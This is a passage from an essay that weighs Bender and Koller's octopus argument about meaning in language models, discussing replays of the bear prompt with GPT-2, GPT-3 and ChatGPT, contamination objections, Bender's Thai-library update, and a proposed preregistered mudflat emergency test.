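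The other option is to stop treating the bear prompt as a test of meaning. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's work on how symbols connect to the world, and he takes a position of this kind about ChatGPT. In *Language writ large*, he admits to being surprised by what it can do but denies that it understands. He adds that nobody understands how it does this. Someone who held the same view of the bear prompt could accept any number of good answers without changing their mind about meaning.

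This move has a precedent in the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on common sense. At a 2015 symposium that Michael attended, somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the challenge, what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. She replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Systems later scored above 90%, and researchers found flaws that made the test easier than its designers had intended.

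Bender and Koller give the same answer about machine translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in each language, without seeing any translations. Bender and Koller say that if these systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, not that the paper's conclusion is wrong. They could say the same about good answers to the bear prompt.

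Anyone who makes this move every time a system passes a test can never be wrong, as Michael warns. The move also weakens the evidence that a failed test would provide for the premises. Suppose that someone who accepts both premises gives a pure language model a 5% chance of producing good advice, while someone who rejects them gives it 80%. Good advice then multiplies the odds against the premises by 16 (0.80 / 0.05), while bad advice multiplies the odds in their favor by about 4.8 (0.95 / 0.20). If the person who accepts the premises says after seeing good advice that a system without meaning had a 60% chance anyway, the first factor drops to about 1.3 (0.80 / 0.60), but the second also drops, to 2 (0.40 / 0.20).

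### What Bender and Koller commit themselves to

The paper supports both readings of the bear example. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They are claiming that such a test exists, and no finite number of passes can refute that, since the next test might be the sensitive one. Koller similarly wrote in the online chat at the July 2020 conference, which Michael quotes, that unrestricted communication "will eventually expose" a system that learned only from form.

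But Bender and Koller also name a specific test, the plea about the bear. They say O would be found out there, if A lived long enough to notice. A good answer from a pure language model contradicts this claim but not the general one. Without an example, though, the general claim is much less interesting, because it doesn't specify when "eventually" is or how sensitive a "sufficiently sensitive" test must be.

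Bender and Koller also accept that a system could do well without learning meaning "in evaluations where perfection is not expected anyway", if it had memorised enough responses. They doubt that this could lead to human-like understanding, because people keep having new things to say and O, their octopus, would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That argument is decisive only against memorising whole replies. A system without meaning could also learn patterns that cover messages it has never seen, as GPT-3 evidently did with three-digit sums. O does something similar when he treats talk of coconuts and rope like earlier talk of mangos and nails.

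Bender and Koller's remaining explanation for good results is that A supplies the meaning herself, as she does when O congratulates her on the catapult. That doesn't explain good advice about a bear. When they put Crocodile Dundee into the prompt, GPT-2 had him say, "Just hug it and die." A could understand that as easily as she could understand good advice, so her interpretation can't be what makes some advice good. A defender could reply that the quality also comes from people, those who wrote the safety advice in the training text. That may be true, but it is an argument about recall and needs evidence about what was in the model's training text.

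### Four objections to the replays

Chat models are trained on more than form, including human demonstrations, ratings and often images. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension datasets, because these specify how one text relates to another. They also mention dialogues annotated for success as a possible source of grounding, and a user's rating of a chat reply is much the same. So a good answer from ChatGPT can't refute the claim that form alone teaches no meaning.

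The objection doesn't apply to the advice that Gwern Branwen got from the base version of GPT-3. His replay is the most relevant one, but it is also one of the worst documented.

Critics who exempt chat models from the octopus argument can no longer argue that ChatGPT lacks understanding because it learned only from form. Bender (2023) doesn't make this exemption in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital. She writes in her slides that language models "are trained with just form" and have not understood. If that description covers ChatGPT, its good answers count against the argument as much as GPT-3's do.

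The prompt was published in 2020, so the training data of any model trained since then may include it. That is unlikely for GPT-3, which OpenAI had described before Bender and Koller presented the paper.

Contamination also might not help a model answer well. The paper prints GPT-2's useless completions immediately after the prompt, so a model that had memorised the page would repeat them. Later discussions in which people explain what a good answer would be are a greater concern, as is the chance that a developer trained a chat model on well-known failures. Changing the nouns, as the forum user did with the wayfarble, removes the exact prompt but keeps the familiar form of the question.

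A model can also recall general advice about wildlife. This isn't contamination, since the advice is neither the test nor a discussion of it. Michael's main complaint about Branwen's trial is that the bear was supposed to be something new. Roughly recalling what the US National Park Service recommends has little to do with handling a new situation.

The octopus overhears only two people, whereas a model's training text includes a vast amount about bears. Defenders of the paper can't easily appeal to this difference, because Bender and Koller write that the quantity of form "is not relevant to our point" and allow the octopus to listen for as long as he likes.

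However, listening for longer would teach O about bears only if A and B started to mention them. In the story, O therefore lacks both contact with the world and information about bears, and either lack could explain his failure. GPT-3's training text included accounts by people who had met bears, so GPT-3 lacked only the contact. If GPT-3 can give good advice, much of O's difficulty probably came from what A and B happened to talk about.

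A text answer doesn't show whether the system could pick out a bear or a stick. This matters to Bender and Koller, who say that O couldn't choose the right object from several laid in front of him. They also imagine showing a photograph of dogs to a model whose training never connected text with pictures, and asking it how many of the dogs are jumping. They call such tests ridiculous and "patently unfair" to make the point that the training data lack what the tests require.

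But A asks O for advice in words, not to point at anything, and Bender and Koller say that giving this advice takes "the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities". If a model without this ability gives good advice, they are wrong about what the advice requires, even if they are right that the model couldn't recognise a bear. Someone who makes this objection can keep their account of meaning, but can no longer use the bear example to test it.

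### What the authors have said about it

Bender responded most clearly to this kind of criticism in the 2020 conference chat, after participants asked whether O might get by with vague replies or whether B might know nothing about bears. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports her answer that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A under what circumstances" but what is missing from O's input. Michael accordingly calls the octopus test "illustrative, not diagnostic" and says that replaying it with GPT-3 misses its purpose.

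It is reasonable to read the octopus story as an illustration, which an experiment can neither refute nor support. That reading is harder to apply to the appendices, where Bender and Koller used their thesis to explain a real system's failure.

Michael had also raised a test that GPT-3 did well on. OpenAI asked people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, and they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Bender commented to him that human capabilities surely "extend far beyond generating journalistic prose". This is true, and Michael agrees that the test was weak. Her comment also shows how the argument from a sensitive enough test works in practice, since the discussion moves on to something harder once a model passes.

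In November 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT came out, Bender was still using GPT-2 to play the octopus. Her hospital slides show A pleading for help and O answering "The bear is chasing me!" and then, as in the 2020 footnote, that A won't get away with this. Bender labelled both replies as GPT-2's, so she didn't mislead anyone about their source. But her audience had come to hear about ChatGPT, and some of them may well have concluded that it answers the same way.

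Using an old model's failures in this way is risky even if the conclusion is right. Listeners who try the prompt themselves and get sensible advice may decide that the speaker's other warnings are out of date too. Bender cites much better evidence in the same lecture. Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Bing, Bard and Claude nine questions about debunked race-based medical formulas, five times each. All four repeated race-based medicine in some of their answers. A doctor deciding whether to use ChatGPT in 2023 could learn something from those results, but not from GPT-2's reply to the bear prompt.

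The slides also present a thought experiment that Bender labels a "2023 update". You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with food and unlimited time. Somebody has removed every document that contains pictures or any text that isn't Thai. Can you learn Thai? Bender considers strategies such as finding the translation of a book you know well, and concludes that only those that bring in outside information work.

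The objection about volume doesn't apply to the library story, because its reader has a whole national collection and not just two people's messages. The story also has no emergency in which someone asks the reader for advice, and Bender doesn't deny in her slides that after enough years the reader could write passable Thai without understanding it. Since the story includes no prediction about answers, a better answer from a language model is not evidence against it.

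Guerzhoy asks his students whether the octopus could get started from physical and mathematical constants such as π. A reader in the library might likewise recognise the digits of π, which complicates the library story. Bender could fairly count this as outside information, because the reader already knows about circles. Neither the library story nor the bear prompt shows how much of such knowledge a learner needs to begin with.

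### A fairer test

A test of whether a pure language model can help in an emergency would need a model whose developers disclose its training text. Testers would have to filter chat models' answers out of any text from after 2022, because the web now contains many of them. Learning to predict those answers would indirectly give a model some of the benefit of the human ratings used to train the chat models.

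The emergency should be new, not an old one with different nouns. Suppose A is sinking into a mudflat as the tide comes in, with only two tea trays to help her. The training text will include advice about mud, but the testers can search it to check that nobody escapes on tea trays. They should then write a second version that replaces the trays with two tea towels. Trays are stiff, so she can lay them flat and spread her weight on them, while towels would be nearly useless for that. A model that has learned something about trays should therefore change its answer, while one that recalls stock advice will give much the same answer both times.

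Following Michael's point about tasks, the testers could write the plea as the latest message in a long exchange between A and B in which B has always replied helpfully, so that the most likely continuation is also helpful. They could try different wordings on practice emergencies but would have to settle on one before the real ones. Since Koller expects failure to show up eventually, A should also be able to write back, perhaps to say that one of the trays has sunk.

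The testers need to decide what counts as a pass and where a completion ends before anyone sees an answer. The three criteria for bear advice would also work here, with the trays in place of the sticks. Coastguards or others who know about mud could score the answers blind.

A hundred emergencies with 20 completions each would be enough for a useful test. Averaging the completions reduces the effect of luck in sampling, but the number of emergencies matters more, because 20 answers about one mudflat show little about how a model would handle other emergencies. With 100 emergencies, the margin of error on the average score is at most about ten percentage points (1.96 × 0.5 / √100 ≈ 0.10).

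People should answer the same pleas by text, under a time limit, and the scorers should receive these human replies mixed in with the model's. The model has to match these people, not an ideal rescuer. Most of them will never have been stuck on a mudflat, and some will give terrible advice.

Supporters and critics of the octopus argument should also write down beforehand what they would conclude from each result. If the model did as well as people, someone who had expected it to fail would have to say whether the model had learned some meaning or rescuing A had never required any.
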